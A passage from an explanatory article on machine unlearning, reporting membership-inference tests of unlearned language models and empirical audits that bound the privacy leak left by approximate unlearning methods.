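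The retrained models should have scored about 0.5. They did on scientific papers, but on books they scored as low as 0.122. The unseen books came from a different group than the deleted ones, and the base models had probably not read that group in pre-training, so the score reflected a difference unrelated to the deletion. For Qwen, replacing the unseen books with unused books from the same group as the deleted ones raised the score from 0.257 to 0.523.

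Gulati and Wunder then tested three approximate methods on Llama with the scientific papers, where the test had worked. To pass, a method had to bring the membership score close to chance and change the loss on the deleted records at least half as much as retraining did. It also had to leave the loss on the retained records almost unchanged and keep the model useful. No version of any method passed, though some that badly damaged the model would have passed on the membership score alone.

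### Audits compared with proofs

A successful attack shows that a leak exists, subject to statistical error. If the attack fails, a different attacker might still find a leak. A proof applies to every attacker, but only under its assumptions, and an audit can reveal when a real network violates them.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo found such a case in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026). In each run, they added a random half of 4,500 candidate images to the training data, trained a network and then scrubbed those images from it. The auditor used the scrubbed network to guess whether each of 3,000 candidates had been in the training data. The more guesses are right, the larger ε must be, so the audit gives a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence.

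They applied this audit to a noisy Newton-style step whose certificate assumes a convex loss. On a small CIFAR-100 network, whose loss is not convex, the lower bound was 142.5 for the Newton-style step and 81.5 for simple further training on the retained images. After the Newton-style step, the network still classified 67% of the deleted images correctly, compared with 51% of new images. The deleted images were a random sample, so a network retrained without them should have classified both sets about equally well. On a language model trained on Shakespeare, the bound was lower for the Newton-style step (4.2) than for further training (16.1).

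The figure of 142.5 covers about 2,250 deleted images together, so the leak about any one image may be small. The audit also sets δ to zero, a condition that Gaussian noise can never meet, so the figure does not directly contradict a certificate that allows a positive δ. The high rate of correct guesses is still good evidence that the step left a leak.

The noisy fine-tuning method that Koloskova had earlier helped design passed the same kind of audit, with lower bounds near zero. This agrees with its proof, but the bounds stayed near zero even when the researchers set the promised ε as high as 100,000, which guarantees almost nothing. The proven limit may be far above the actual leak, or the audit may be too weak to detect the leak. The same doubt applies to the bounds of thousands of nats for Fisher forgetting.

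On simple convex problems, where the researchers could analyse the mechanism directly, the audit's lower bounds came much closer to the certified values, though the bound was still zero for a noisy Newton step on logistic loss.
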